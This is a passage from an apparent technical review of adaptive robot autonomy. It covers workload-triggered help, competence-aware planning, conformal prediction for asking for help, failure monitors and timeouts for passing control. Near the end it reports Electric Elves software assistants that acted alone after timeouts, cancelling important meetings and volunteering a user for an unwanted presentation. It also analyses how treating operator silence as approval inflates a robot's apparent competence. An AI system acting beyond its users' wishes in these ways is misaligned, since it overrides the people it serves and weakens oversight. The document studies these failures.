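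The flag shows that the operator has too much work but not how much to take away. Removing work in steps is gentler. For example, robots could first skip unreadable gauges on routine rounds, then also stop asking about blocked aisles if the overload persisted. But, as Heard and colleagues note, the system has to wait for the effect of each step while the operator is still overloaded.

Small steps can also switch on and off repeatedly when the estimate stays close to the threshold. Suppose predicted performance runs 0.71, 0.69, 0.72, 0.68, 0.71, 0.69 over 25 seconds. With a single threshold of 0.70, automation would switch five times. With SAHRTA's two thresholds, it switches on at the second value and stays on, because no value comes near 0.85, the threshold for switching off. After each switch, the operator has to work out again who is doing what, so frequent switching can raise the workload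 it is supposed to lower. Porat and colleagues cite a similar result, in which planning software that revised its plans for a group of vehicles too rapidly overloaded the operator and made the whole system perform worse.

Separate thresholds for giving and removing help don't stop the system from switching back and forth if help raises the score from below the lower threshold to above the upper one. If an operator scores 0.65 alone and 0.90 with help, the system will keep giving help and taking it away, only more slowly than with a single threshold. SAHRTA's averages suggest that the gap between its thresholds was about right for overload: performance was 0.56 without help and 0.77 with automation, which is still below the upper threshold. At some moments, though, performance would have gone above it. A designer therefore needs to know how much help changes the score before choosing thresholds.

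Delay can also prevent rapid switching. Aricò and colleagues used only one threshold and relied on the 30-second average to keep the estimate steady. Cabrall and colleagues designed their automation to help quickly but withdraw only after the driver had spent 4.5 seconds looking at the road. However, a system that reconsidered its decision only every five minutes could leave somebody overloaded for five minutes.

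### Whether timing makes the difference

Most experiments on workload-triggered help compare it with no help. They can show that the help is useful, but it might have been just as useful at any other time. To isolate the benefit of timing, an experiment must compare workload-triggered help with the same amount of help given at random times, or with help given all the time, and the SAHRTA pilot made neither comparison.

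The EEG experiment did not either. Twelve students near the end of their training at a French civil aviation school each handled two 15-minute traffic scenarios, one with adaptive help and one without. Traffic was light for the first five minutes, then built up to five minutes of heavy traffic. The adaptive help changed the radar screen when a student's EEG index crossed a personal threshold. The screen then showed only critical alerts, highlighted the calling aircraft and hid aircraft irrelevant to the sector.

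The help came on more often in heavy traffic (p = 0.04), and the EEG index there was lower with help than without (p = 0.04). The students also reacted faster overall with help (p = 0.045), but the difference in their NASA-TLX scores was not significant (p = 0.068). With 12 people and several tests, results this close to the usual cut-off of 0.05 could easily change if the study were repeated. Aricò and colleagues argue that constant help might push workload too low, but they didn't test this. A screen that always hides irrelevant aircraft might be better.

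Cabrall and colleagues came closer to testing timing. Their 31 participants steered a simulated car at a constant 70 km/h and had to change a CD six times per drive. In one condition they did all the steering. In the "backup" condition they steered, and the automation took over when they looked away. In the "forced" condition the car steered itself until the driver looked away, then handed back control.

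| | Manual | Backup | Forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time with automated steering | 0% | 22% | 76% |
| Average distance from lane centre (median) | 0.54 m | 0.33 m | 0.18 m |
| Largest distance from lane centre (median) | 2.49 m | 1.67 m | 3.14 m |
| NASA-TLX score (median) | 46.7 | 31.7 | 46.7 |

The forced condition had more than three times as much automation as the backup condition, yet its worst errors were nearly twice as large, because the help disappeared just when drivers needed it. Part of the difference may also have come from the simulator's steering wheel, which could be off-centre when drivers got control back. These figures don't show that part-time help is better than constant help, because the simulated automation never failed and would have kept the car in the middle of the lane if it had steered all the time. Drivers also looked away from the road more when they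 had the backup, which would be a problem if the automation could fail.

Parasuraman and colleagues compared adaptive help with help on a fixed schedule. Sixteen people each supervised one uncrewed aircraft and one ground vehicle in twelve five-minute missions. Some missions had no automation. In others, software took over identifying targets halfway through, whether or not the person needed help. In the adaptive missions, it took over only if the person had noticed fewer than half of the first four icon changes. In the second half of the missions, people noticed 57.8% of changes with adaptive help and 42.9% with scheduled help. They rated their workload at 23.8 out of 100 with adaptive help, 32.5 with scheduled help and 42.5 with no automation.

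This is weaker evidence for adapting to the individual than it looks, because the software withheld its help in only 4 of the 64 adaptive missions. In the other 60, people got the same help at the same minute as in the scheduled missions. Even if people in those four missions had gone from noticing no changes to noticing all of them, the average would have risen by only about 6 percentage points, and the actual difference was 15. Parasuraman and colleagues also got the same statistical results when they left out the people who had gone without help. Something other than timing must therefore have caused most of the difference, and the experiment gives no way to tell what it was.

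A laboratory experiment with a simpler task separated the two effects better. In one group, a tracking task switched between manual and automatic based on each person's EEG. A second group got the same sequence of switches, which was therefore unrelated to their own brain activity. A third group got a random sequence. Switching based on a person's own EEG improved performance and lowered reported workload, which supports the idea that timing matters, at least for following a moving target on a screen.

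Adaptation can also backfire. In an experiment that combined driving with watching for threats, driving automation that adapted to task demands raised workload and worsened performance. The automation seemed to disengage people from the task, so even providing it at busy moments didn't help.

### New people and new tasks

The experiments give little reason to expect that one workload estimator would work for every operator at a site. Aricò and colleagues calibrated their software for each student, including the choice of brain rhythms and the threshold. Doing the same at the inspection site would require each operator to wear an electrode cap and do six minutes of practice tasks, and perhaps to repeat this after a change in the work.

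Wilson and Russell's 2007 experiment with uncrewed aircraft supports calibrating help to each operator. The researchers used a neural network to detect periods of high workload from operators' bodily signals, and they determined the task difficulty at which help started separately for each operator. According to Porat and colleagues' summary, help tailored to the individual had greater potential benefit than help based on the group's average performance.

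Changing the task is at least as difficult. SAHRTA depends on identifying the operator's current task, which it inferred in the simulation from the last key press or joystick movement. An operator phoning the fire brigade touches neither, so the system would still register their previous task. Heard and colleagues accept that recognising a person's task in a changing environment is hard, and they plan to add software for it. Cabrall and colleagues also warn that their limits of 1.5 and 4.5 seconds came from pilot tests and would need to be found again for a different set-up.

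There is a strong case for starting with the number of waiting requests, despite its faults, because it needs no calibration and works for any operator. A site could then compare it with occasional workload ratings from its operators to find the queue length at which each begins to struggle.

### Whether the system or the operator should trigger the change

If operators adjust the robot's autonomy themselves, nobody else has to estimate their workload. Perceptronics Solutions (2007) describes a delegation interface, which lets operators hand work to the automation when they choose, much as a manager instructs a subordinate. The company noted that little research existed on people supervising uncrewed vehicles, particularly with automation. In a later study that Porat and colleagues cite, pilots could switch between four modes of control, from manual flying to high-level commands. The approach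 seemed promising for supervising several aircraft, and the pilots also asked to be able to mix modes within a single task.

The operator also has information that an estimator lacks. An operator who sees two robots nearing the stairs can hand over other work beforehand, whereas SAHRTA predicts performance only from its past workload estimates. But the operator has to remember to switch, and people absorbed in one robot may not notice how far behind they are with the others. In Cabrall and colleagues' study, 22 of the 31 drivers liked the automatic backup best, although three commented that they would rather switch by hand.

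One project compared the two approaches in a simulation of controlling several uncrewed aircraft. In one condition, operators' bodily signals activated partial automation and cues about priorities. In another, operators activated the same aids themselves, and in a third they had no aids. In the first session, manual activation worked slightly better than activation by bodily signals. *Coadaptive Aiding and Automation Enhance Operator Performance* extends the idea of adaptive help to a system and a user who adapt to each other. They have little time to do so in a first session, so practice might change the result.

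The inspection site could combine approaches, letting the operator switch at any time and letting the software step in by itself only after a minute of sustained overload. At first, the software should only hold back routine messages and sort the queue, since an overloaded operator can't check what robots do with wider permissions.

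## Estimating whether the robot can do the task

An overloaded operator can leave a robot to act alone only if the robot will manage the task unsupervised. To judge that, designers need to know whether the robot has the right equipment, how often it has succeeded in similar situations, and whether it is failing right now. These change at different speeds. Equipment changes when a technician fits or removes a part, and a success record builds up over weeks, but even a robot with an excellent record can start failing within seconds, for example if a wheel gets stuck.

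### Equipment and success records

Equipment is the easiest thing to check. *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of CoBot, an office robot that fetches and delivers things but has no arms, so people have to load and unload its basket. Experience won't change this, so a designer can record the limit when the robot enters service. At the inspection site, a list of the robots that carry a gas detector is enough, as long as somebody updates it when a detector goes for repair.

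A success record is harder to interpret. If a robot has opened 20 doors without a failure, its failure rate could still be higher than most sites would accept, because a robot that fails at 14% of doors would have a run like that about one time in 20. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 successes in a row. The estimate also depends on which situations count as similar. If all 20 doors were light, the robot may still be unable to open a heavy one.

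In 2020, Basich and colleagues introduced a competence-aware system that learns from the operator's reactions instead of waiting for failures. A robot using this system can learn that a door is too heavy for it without damaging the door.

### The three models in a competence-aware system

The domain model describes the robot's world as a set of states, such as "in front of a closed door", and a set of actions, such as pushing the door. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a takes the robot from state s to state s′, and C(s, a) is the cost of taking action a in state s, such as the time it takes. A plan assigns an action to every state. The best plan has the lowest expected total cost of reaching the goal.

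The autonomy model contains the four levels of autonomy. The autonomy profile, κ (kappa), lists the only levels the planner may choose for each action in each state. Designers can permanently fix some of these entries as an upper limit for safety and let others change with experience. The model also includes μ (mu), the cost of working at a given level, such as the time a car spends waiting for a remote operator.

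The human-feedback model predicts the operator's reaction, which can be one of four signals: approval, refusal, override or silence. λ (lambda) is the probability of each signal, and ρ (rho) is the burden on the operator, including time, effort and stress. τ (tau) is the probability that an operator who takes over will bring the robot to state s′. Since λ and τ are usually unknown at first, the robot estimates them from past reactions.

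The planner chooses an action and a level together. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, a later paper by the same group, prints the rule for where each choice leads:

| Level | Probability of reaching state s′ |
|---|---|
| 1. The human acts | τ(s, a, s′) |
| 2. The human approves first | λ(approval) × T(s, a, s′) + λ(refusal) × [s = s′] |
| 3. The human watches and can override | λ(silence) × T(s, a, s′) + λ(override) × τ(s, a, s′) |
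| 4. No human takes part | T(s, a, s′) |

The term [s = s′] equals 1 if the state stays the same and 0 if it changes, so a refusal leaves the robot in the same state. Silence at level 3 has the same effect as approval at level 2. The 2022 version differs in that an approved action goes ahead under supervision, and a person who happens to be present can also override a robot at level 4.

The penalty for each choice combines C, μ and ρ, in the simplest case as a weighted sum, so the operator's effort counts against a plan in the same way as a delay. If the designers gave that effort no weight, the robot would ask for help whenever doing so saved time.

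Basich and colleagues use "competence" to mean the level of autonomy with the lowest cost when the operator's true reactions are known. This differs from reliability, since a robot that could open every door would still have low competence if its operator refused to let it try. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the system eventually chooses the lowest-cost level in every state.

### Learning to open a door

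Suppose an inspection robot has to go through doors between buildings, and κ at first allows only levels 1 and 2. In this invented example, having the operator steer the robot through by remote control costs 8 units. A request for approval costs 3, mostly for the operator's time. Opening a door while the operator watches costs 2, plus 8 if the operator takes over. Opening it alone costs 1.

After 40 requests at closed doors, the robot has received 20 approvals and 20 refusals, so it estimates λ(approval) at 0.5. Because a refusal leaves it at the same door, it would need to ask twice on average to get through, at an expected cost of 3 / 0.5 = 6. That is less than 8, so it plans to ask.

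However, the operator has been approving light doors and refusing heavy ones, and the robot's model doesn't include weight. At a light door, the robot asks once and incurs a penalty of 3. At a heavy door, the operator refuses, but the robot still estimates a 50% chance of approval next time, so it could keep asking until somebody intervenes.

Once the model includes the weight of the door, the estimated approval rate becomes 100% for light doors and 0% for heavy ones. The robot then asks only at light doors and leaves heavy ones to the operator from the start, at a cost of 8.

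The requests at light doors are now a formality. Level 3 might have a lower cost, but κ doesn't allow it. The system therefore uses gated exploration, which lets the robot try a higher level only after a person agrees. Suppose the operator agrees and then takes over at 2 of the next 40 light doors. The override rate is 5%, so opening a light door under supervision has an average cost of 2 + 0.05 × 8 = 2.4, compared with 3 for asking. If the operator had taken over at more than one door in eight, asking first would still have the lower cost.

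Level 4 would have an estimated cost of only 1, and the robot could ask to try it next. But this estimate depends entirely on T, the robot's model of what happens when it pushes a door. A person can catch the model's errors at level 3 but may not be there to do so at level 4. Before agreeing, the operator should find out why the two overrides happened. If someone was standing behind the door both times, the robot needs a way to detect people there, however low the average cost is.

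### Tests in simulated delivery and driving

Basich and colleagues applied their system to simulated deliveries and simulated driving. The driving example in their 2022 paper shows why κ must distinguish between actions. A car is stuck behind a parked truck on a narrow road and can't see whether anything is coming the other way. It can wait, edge out for a better view, or pass the truck. At first the car might need approval for all driving when it can't see ahead, but it may learn to edge out alone because the person in the car accepts that risk. Passing the truck from the same position is far more dangerous.

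*Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* describes software that adds distinctions missing from the robot's model, such as the weight of the door. The software looks for situations that the robot has encountered at least 30 times and in which the operator's reactions appear random. It then searches the planner's unused sensor data for a feature that correlates with those reactions. If the feature improves predictions enough on data held back for testing, the software adds it to the model.

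In the experiments, a simulated robot delivered packages on a campus with road crossings and doors. At first, it needed a human to act or approve at every obstacle. Its model covered only the traffic at crossings and whether doors were open, while the simulated operator also considered visibility at crossings and the size and opening mechanism of doors. The operator's signal was random 5% of the time. To make the task harder, the researchers made door colour match door size exactly in one building, so the software could easily have picked the wrong feature.

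When each delivery ran between randomly chosen rooms, the improved system eventually chose the optimal autonomy level in nearly 100% of states, averaged over ten trials. It added only features that influenced the operator. The original system improved by only a few percentage points. When the robot repeated a single delivery, the original system stayed below 40% even in the states it had visited, more than 40 percentage points behind the improved system. It also used over 100 more feedback signals.

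On the single route, though, the improved system never learned that visibility mattered at crossings, because the robot used only one crossing. A robot that does the same inspection round every day could similarly collect hundreds of approvals and still have no basis for predicting what the operator would do in another part of the plant.

These results also depend on a simulated operator who knows what the robot can do and reacts consistently apart from the 5% noise. The 2022 paper draws partly on preliminary tests with a prototype vehicle, but the evidence for the learning method comes mainly from simulation.

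*Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness* (Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein, 2023) bases its predictions on who is on duty and whether that person is busy or tired. The original system assumed a single operator who is always consistent and safe. In one example, a robot can reach a destination worth 100 points only by crossing ice. An expert operator can steer it across, but an apprentice would probably steer it into the water, and each is on duty half the time. The original system can't distinguish the two, so it estimates that operators succeed on ice about half the time and always sends the robot to a destination worth 10 points instead. With the newer system, the robot crosses the ice when an expert is on duty.

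Mahmud and colleagues assume that the robot always has correct information about the operator's state. A duty roster can supply the operator's name and experience, but fatigue is about as hard to measure as workload.

### Asking when several plans are plausible

A robot with a good success record can still be about to do the wrong thing. One warning sign is that several different actions look reasonable. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system that asks for help in such cases. If someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter, the robot should ask which one. KnowNo turns instructions into plans using a large language model, which is software that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next.

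KnowNo works in four steps:

1. The language model proposes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds option E for anything not listed.
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which step is correct. The probability it gives each letter is the confidence in that option.
3. The software keeps every option whose confidence reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the operator, who can choose one of the remaining options or stop the robot if the correct one is missing.

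A statistical method called conformal prediction sets the threshold. Engineers first collect N example situations, the calibration set, and label the correct option in each. They then score each situation as 1 minus the confidence in the correct option, so a high score means that the model gave the right answer a low probability. They also choose an acceptable error rate, ε (epsilon). The threshold comes from the score at this position when they sort the scores from smallest to largest:

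position = (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up

With 100 calibration cases and ε = 0.1, (100 + 1) × (1 − 0.1) = 90.9, which rounds up to 91, so the cutoff is the 91st smallest score. If that score is 0.8, the software keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. A robot with a confidence of 0.5 in the plastic bowl and 0.4 in the metal one keeps both options and asks which to use. If the confidences are 0.9 and 0.05, it puts the plastic bowl in the microwave without asking.

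This works because the score of a new situation from the same source is equally likely to fall in any of the 101 positions among the 100 calibration scores. The chance that it is no higher than the 91st smallest is therefore at least 91/101, or just over 90%. Whenever that happens, the correct option is among those the software keeps.

The argument holds even if the model's confidences are inaccurate. Ren and colleagues also tried GPT-3.5, an older language model that was biased towards options D and E. The system still reached its target success rate of 85%, but it needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for the main model. A poorly calibrated model therefore takes up more of the operator's time.

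### What the guarantee covers

If the operator always answers correctly, the robot will end up with the right plan in at least 1 − ε of cases. This rate is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new situations. With any one calibration set of 100 examples, the true rate could easily be three percentage points lower. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 examples and a stricter threshold, so that the target would hold for 99% of calibration sets. For tasks with several steps, labelling 400 examples took them about four hours.

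Tasks with several steps need another adjustment, because each action changes the situations that follow. Ren and colleagues score each sequence by the lowest confidence in a correct option at any step. They use the resulting threshold at every step, and the guarantee covers the whole sequence.

In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, but it had been told only some of them. Over 50 trials with a target success rate of 75%, the robot chose correct plans in 76%, compared with 41% without help, and completed the task in 74%. But it asked for help in 58% of steps and 92% of trials, which would be a heavy load for someone also supervising other robots.

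The 1 − ε rate also includes the cases in which the operator made the choice. In a kitchen experiment with a target of 85%, the robot asked in 67% of cases and acted alone in the other 33%. The guarantee would allow up to 15 errors in 100 cases, and all of them could be among the 33 in which the robot acted alone, so in principle it could be wrong nearly half the time when it doesn't ask. Anyone who uses the method to set an autonomy limit should separately measure the error rate when the robot acts alone.

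The guarantee covers only the choice of plan, not its execution. In the kitchen, 87% of the plans were correct but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. The method also assumes that the text given to the language model describes the objects correctly. If the vision software labels a collapsed worker as a tarpaulin, the robot may confidently choose a plan for dealing with a tarpaulin.

The 90% guarantee lapses when conditions differ from those during calibration, even though the documentation will still state it. If the inspection site's calibration cases all date from the dry summer, the scores in muddy November no longer come from the same source, so the argument about the 101 positions no longer applies. The robot may then ask for help more often, or it may become confident in wrong options and ask less.

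### Detecting a failure while it happens

A robot can also choose the right plan and then fail to carry it out. Recent research on this problem focuses on robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. According to *SAFE* (2025), these models succeed at 80–90% of tasks like those in their training but only 30–60% of new ones.

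The detector in *SAFE* reads the model's internal features, the numbers the model computes just before it produces a movement. When the researchers plotted these features, failed runs from different tasks fell in the same region. In one run, the features moved into this region after the robot dropped a pot. The researchers trained a small neural network on successful and failed runs to turn the features into a failure score. They only had to label each run as a success or failure, without marking when it went wrong.

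They compared this detector with several others in simulation. The table shows how likely each detector is, in percent, to score a randomly chosen failed run higher than a randomly chosen successful one, where random scores would give 50.

| Signal | Tasks in the detector's training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Internal features, read by a small network | 81.4 | 78.0 |
| Internal features, compared with stored runs | 81.3 | 73.9 |
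| Agreement between successive planned movements | 74.2 | 73.7 |
| Variation among ten sampled movements | 71.3 | 70.8 |
| Lowest probability in the model's output | 55.8 | 61.6 |

Some signals are unavailable for some models, so the averages don't all cover the same models and small differences between them mean little. But the probabilities a model assigns to its outputs are clearly a poor guide to failure. On OpenVLA, one of the models tested, they did little better than chance. A version of the new detector again performed best on a real robot arm with 13 tasks, though comparing internal features with stored runs came close.

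Speed also matters for a detector that runs while the robot moves. Sampling ten movements instead of one made one of the models about 1.5 times slower and another about 2.2 times slower. Reading the internal features took less than a millisecond.

*SAFE* uses a form of conformal prediction to decide when to raise an alarm, with a threshold that changes during the run. The researchers compute the threshold from successful runs. If they choose a false-alarm rate of 10%, at most 10% of successful runs should trigger an alarm at any point. The 10% limit doesn't apply to the number of failures the detector misses. They also calibrate the threshold on familiar tasks but use it on new ones, where the assumption behind the 10% may not hold.

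If failures are rare, a detector can burden the operator with false alarms even when its stated false-alarm rate is accurate. Suppose 5 in 100 runs fail, the detector catches 4 of them, and 10% of the successful runs trigger false alarms. The operator then gets about 14 alarms, of which about 10 are false. Failures are much more common in experiments. On the real arm, for instance, the researchers collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs for each task.

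*SAFE* also measures how early the alarm comes. The researchers marked when a person thought a run had failed or needed help, and found that the detector could raise the alarm early in the run, potentially before that moment. However, they measure this time as a fraction of the run, and an engineer needs it in seconds to check whether the robot would have time to stop before a collision.

Other detectors use only the robot's movements. *ActProbe* (2026) combines how well successive plans agree with how large the planned movements are, and finds these two signals sufficient for detecting failures. A site could use such a detector even if the robot's manufacturer doesn't give access to the model's internal features.

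Checking whether a robot's plans agree can miss failures, because a robot can have consistent plans while carrying the wrong box to the wrong room. Sentinel, a monitor described in the thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), therefore adds a second check, which uses a model that can interpret video to answer questions about whether the task is progressing. Engineers can build Sentinel from a description of the task and a set of successful runs, without collecting failures. The comparison in *SAFE* included an earlier consistency check, but with only ten sampled movements instead of the original 256. Its low score of 65.1 on new tasks may therefore understate how well that check works.

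### Robot vitals

Mud, slopes and worn parts can also impair a robot that has chosen the right plan. *Robot Vitals and Robot Health* (2022) proposes tracking a small set of "vitals", measurements that show how much a robot's performance is deteriorating at a given moment. Each gives a probability that the robot is "suffering", meaning it is likely to perform badly or break down. The paper uses five vitals for its remotely operated robots, four for motion and one for how well the robot can determine its own position.

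*Design of a Health Monitoring System for a Planetary Exploration Rover* (2024) applies the idea with four vitals:

- forward acceleration
- how quickly the distance to the goal changes
- how quickly the heading changes
- how quickly the voltage sent to the motors changes

Each vital gets a value from 0 (normal) to 1 (likely deterioration). No single vital is enough to judge the robot's condition. For example, a rover that has stopped getting closer to its goal might be stuck in sand or driving around a rock. If its motor voltage and acceleration are also abnormal, it is more likely to be stuck.

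Vitals don't depend on the task, so the inspection site could use the same ones for reading gauges and searching for a leak. For example, a rule could withdraw a robot's permission to pass unidentified objects whenever a vital exceeds 0.7. But the rover's four vitals all concern motion, so they can all stay close to 0 while a robot with a dirty lens drives smoothly towards a person on the floor.

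### When the robot is confidently wrong

The dirty lens is dangerous because it can defeat several checks at once. The vision software reports clear floor, so the planner has only one plausible option and doesn't trigger a request for help. The planned movements are consistent, the motors run normally, and the robot's earlier successes count in favour of letting it continue. Adding more monitors helps little if they all rely on the same camera.

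An independent sensor is more useful. If a laser scanner detects something at ankle height where the camera shows clear floor, the robot can stop without relying on the camera. The designers would have to decide which sensor takes precedence. During routine rounds, it makes sense for the robot to stop if either one detects an obstacle.

The site can also check whether an old calibration still holds. Every month, somebody could review 50 randomly chosen decisions. The sample has to include decisions that the robot made alone, because no operator had a chance to notice mistakes in those. With ε = 0.1, the correct option should be missing from the robot's set in about 5 of the 50. If it is missing in 12, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the engineers should tighten the limit until they have collected new calibration cases.

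### When silence isn't approval

Competence-aware systems depend on a person to catch the robot's mistakes. Basich and colleagues assume that the operator understands the robot well enough to stop it from attempting what it can't do. If an operator isn't paying attention, the system learns from reactions unrelated to the robot's ability.

In the door example, the operator took over at 2 of 40 light doors. The operator may have watched all 40 and seen the other 38 go well, or may have watched only half and missed 2 more doors where the robot needed help. In the second case, the true rate would be 10% and the average cost 2.8 instead of 2.4. If the operator had watched none, the recorded override rate would be zero and the average cost would appear to be 2. That is the lowest it can appear, so the robot would have the strongest case for asking to move to level 4 when nobody was supervising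 it.

The simulated operator who gave random signals 5% of the time doesn't test this problem. Random errors go in every direction, so the software can correct for them with enough data, but inattention at level 3 always produces silence, which the system treats as consent. The search for missing features wouldn't detect it either, because it looks for inconsistent reactions, and an operator who never looks at the screen reacts the same way every time.

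Recording whether the operator is busy, as Mahmud and colleagues propose, makes the predictions more accurate but could also make the plan worse. If busy operators rarely override the robot, the transition formula predicts that the robot will usually continue. Unless T includes the failures that an attentive operator would have prevented, the planner may choose difficult actions when the operator is busy. A designer can avoid this by making κ exclude level 3 whenever nobody is available to watch.

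Approvals can also mislead, because an operator with five requests waiting may approve all of them after a glance. In the kitchen experiment, the robot asked for help in 67% of cases. If the operator chose the wrong option in one in ten of those cases, the success rate could fall by almost 7 percentage points, from a target of 85% to about 78%. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee requires faithful help and suggest including human error in future versions.

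*Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* suggests a new signal that operators could use to say they don't know or aren't sure. This would help operators who know they are unsure, but not those who are looking at another screen. The inspection site could count silence as evidence only if the robot's video was open and the operator had no other request to handle. Before raising a robot to level 4, the site should also check what happened at the doors, because a damaged hinge is evidence of failure whether or not the operator was watching.

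## Urgency: how long a robot should wait for an answer

If silence doesn't count as approval, a robot that has asked a question needs another rule for what to do when no answer comes. That rule should depend on the task's priority (how much it matters) and its urgency (how fast it loses value), which often differ. At the inspection site, the decision to shut down a main pump for repairs matters a lot but can wait until the afternoon. A photograph of a thin plume of vapour matters much less, but the wind may disperse the plume within a minute.

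A robot has reason to ask the operator about a high-priority task, because mistakes have serious consequences and the operator usually makes fewer of them. But even a perfect answer is of little use if it comes too late, so high urgency is a reason to act without asking. During a gas leak, priority and urgency are both high, and the robot has to weigh one against the other.

### Strategies for passing control

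Early methods chose only once whether to act, do nothing or ask the user. Eric Horvitz's calendar assistant LookOut, from 1999, compared the expected value of these options but did not account for a late or missing answer. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011, first published in 2002) replaces the single choice with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence that sets out who holds a decision and when it passes to somebody else.

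Each strategy is a string of letters and numbers. H gives the decision to a human, A gives it to the software agent, and a number sets the time limit in minutes. Under H(5)A, the agent asks the human and decides by itself if no answer comes within five minutes. D stands for changing the arrangements with the rest of the team to gain time. Under H(5)DH(5)A, if the human hasn't answered after five minutes, the agent tells the team that the work will be late, waits up to five more minutes and then decides by itself. A strategy can also pass the decision to a second person.

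To compare strategies, Scerri and colleagues use four quantities: the quality of each party's decision, the probability of an answer at each moment, the cost of waiting, and the cost and effect of buying time. For a robot that asks first and decides alone after T minutes, the expected utility is:

EU = ∫₀ᵀ p(t) × [Q(operator) − W(t)] dt + P(no answer by T) × [Q(robot) − W(T)]

Here p(t) describes how likely the answer is to arrive at time t, Q is the average value of a decision, allowing for mistakes, and W(t) is the total value lost by waiting t minutes. The first term covers answers that arrive in time, and the second covers cases in which the robot has to decide for itself. In the full version, Q can also change over time, for example because the robot gathers more information while it waits.

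### Calculating the deadline

In an invented example, a robot searching for a gas leak asks its operator which of two aisles to search first. The operator's answer is worth 100 points and the robot's own choice is worth 60. Response times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of m minutes, so the chance of an answer in the next moment doesn't depend on how long the robot has already waited. Because the gas is spreading, after t minutes of waiting the robot loses 0.8t points a minute, which is 0.8 after one minute and 8 after ten.

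At any moment, waiting a little longer gains 40 points if the answer comes, and answers come at an average rate of 1/m per minute. The expected gain is therefore 40/m points a minute. The robot should stop waiting when this no longer exceeds the cost:

40/m = 0.8t, so t = 50/m

The deadline is 10 minutes if the operator takes 5 minutes on average, and 5 minutes if the operator takes 10. In general, if the cost per minute is c × t:

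deadline = [Q(operator) − Q(robot)] / (c × m)

| | m = 5 minutes | m = 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's choice worth 60, c = 0.8 | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Robot's choice worth 60, c = 1.6 | 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| Robot's choice worth 90, c = 0.8 | 2.5 minutes | 1.25 minutes |

In this formula, the operator's workload raises m, the robot's competence raises Q(robot), and urgency raises c. A rise in any of the three shortens the deadline. The robot should wait less for a slower operator because each minute of waiting is less likely to bring an answer.

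If a task matters ten times as much in every respect, the difference in value between the two decisions and the harm from delay both grow tenfold, so the deadline stays the same. Higher priority justifies a longer wait only if it increases the harm from a mistake more than the harm from a delay.

With m = 5, the ten-minute deadline gives an expected 82.7 points, compared with 80 for waiting without limit and 60 for acting at once. With m = 10, the five-minute deadline gives 68.5 points, compared with 20 for waiting without limit and 60 for acting at once. A deadline therefore improves on waiting without limit far more when the operator is slow to respond.

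### When a deadline doesn't help

Now suppose that the robot loses a constant 5 points for each minute it waits. With m = 5, waiting gains 8 points a minute, which is more than the loss, so the robot should wait until the answer comes. With m = 10, waiting gains only 4 points a minute, so the robot should act at once. A deadline doesn't help in either case, because the gain and loss per minute stay the same however long the robot has waited.

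Scerri and colleagues reach the same conclusion for an agent that has already asked. If each extra minute of waiting does no more harm than the last and the chance of an answer stays constant, the agent should leave the decision with the person indefinitely. This probably applies to many routine jobs, since an idle inspection robot loses about the same amount of work every minute. An engineer who adds a five-minute timeout out of habit makes such a robot give up on an answer that is still worth waiting for.

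The argument fails if a long silence suggests that nobody is there. Suppose the operator takes 5 minutes on average to respond but has left the room in one case out of ten, and delay loses a constant 5 points a minute. The robot should wait at first, but the longer the silence lasts, the more likely it is that the operator is absent. After about 8.4 minutes, the expected loss from waiting longer exceeds the expected gain. A robot that can detect whether the operator is at the desk doesn't have to infer this from the silence.

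### Buying time

Instead of choosing between waiting and acting, a robot can sometimes slow the growth of the waiting cost, for example by switching on fans to disperse the gas at the site. Suppose the robot has waited 10 minutes, with m = 5, and the fans return the waiting cost to its level five minutes earlier. The cost drops from 8 to 4 points a minute and climbs back to 8 over the next five minutes, so the new deadline is minute 15. The operator has a 63% chance of answering in that time. After subtracting the waiting costs, switching on the fans gains about 7.4 points, so it is worthwhile if the fans cost less than that.

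In the exponential model that Scerri and colleagues use, postponing the deadline helps most when the chance of an answer is neither very low nor very high. A person who is unlikely to answer will probably not answer in the extra time either, and a person who answers quickly doesn't need it. Repeated postponements may also become more disruptive, for example when a meeting is moved several times.

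### What went wrong with the Electric Elves

Scerri and colleagues developed strategies after a simpler method had failed in their own office. Electric Elves, a system at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, gave each user a software assistant called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, offered its user as a presenter and ordered lunch. Friday had the same problem as a robot with a busy operator, because the user usually knew best but was often away from the screen while colleagues waited in a meeting room.

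The first version of Friday learned branching rules from its user's earlier choices. One set selected an action and another determined whether to ask the user first. After asking, Friday waited indefinitely for an answer, and colleagues who had heard nothing turned up for meetings and wasted their time. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted alone.

In daily use, this version made some serious mistakes. One Friday assistant cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from a few examples. Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit ran out. A third delayed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. Tambe's own assistant volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give, again after a timeout.

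The five-minute limit was the same wherever the user was. People answered a message on their workstation in five minutes on average, but took an hour on a handheld device and about two days to decide whether to give a presentation. If response times are exponentially distributed, a user with a mean of one hour has an 8% chance of answering within five minutes. The limit also stayed the same however serious a mistake would be. According to the model, H(5)A works well when Friday's decision is about as good as the user's, but very badly when the user's decision is worth ten times as much.

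### How the Markov decision process changed it

The researchers replaced the learned rules with a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of states and actions like the one a competence-aware system plans with. Each meeting's MDP had about 2,800 states, which included the user's location, the time left before the meeting and any reply. Friday could ask, wait, delay the meeting, cancel it or announce whether the user would attend.

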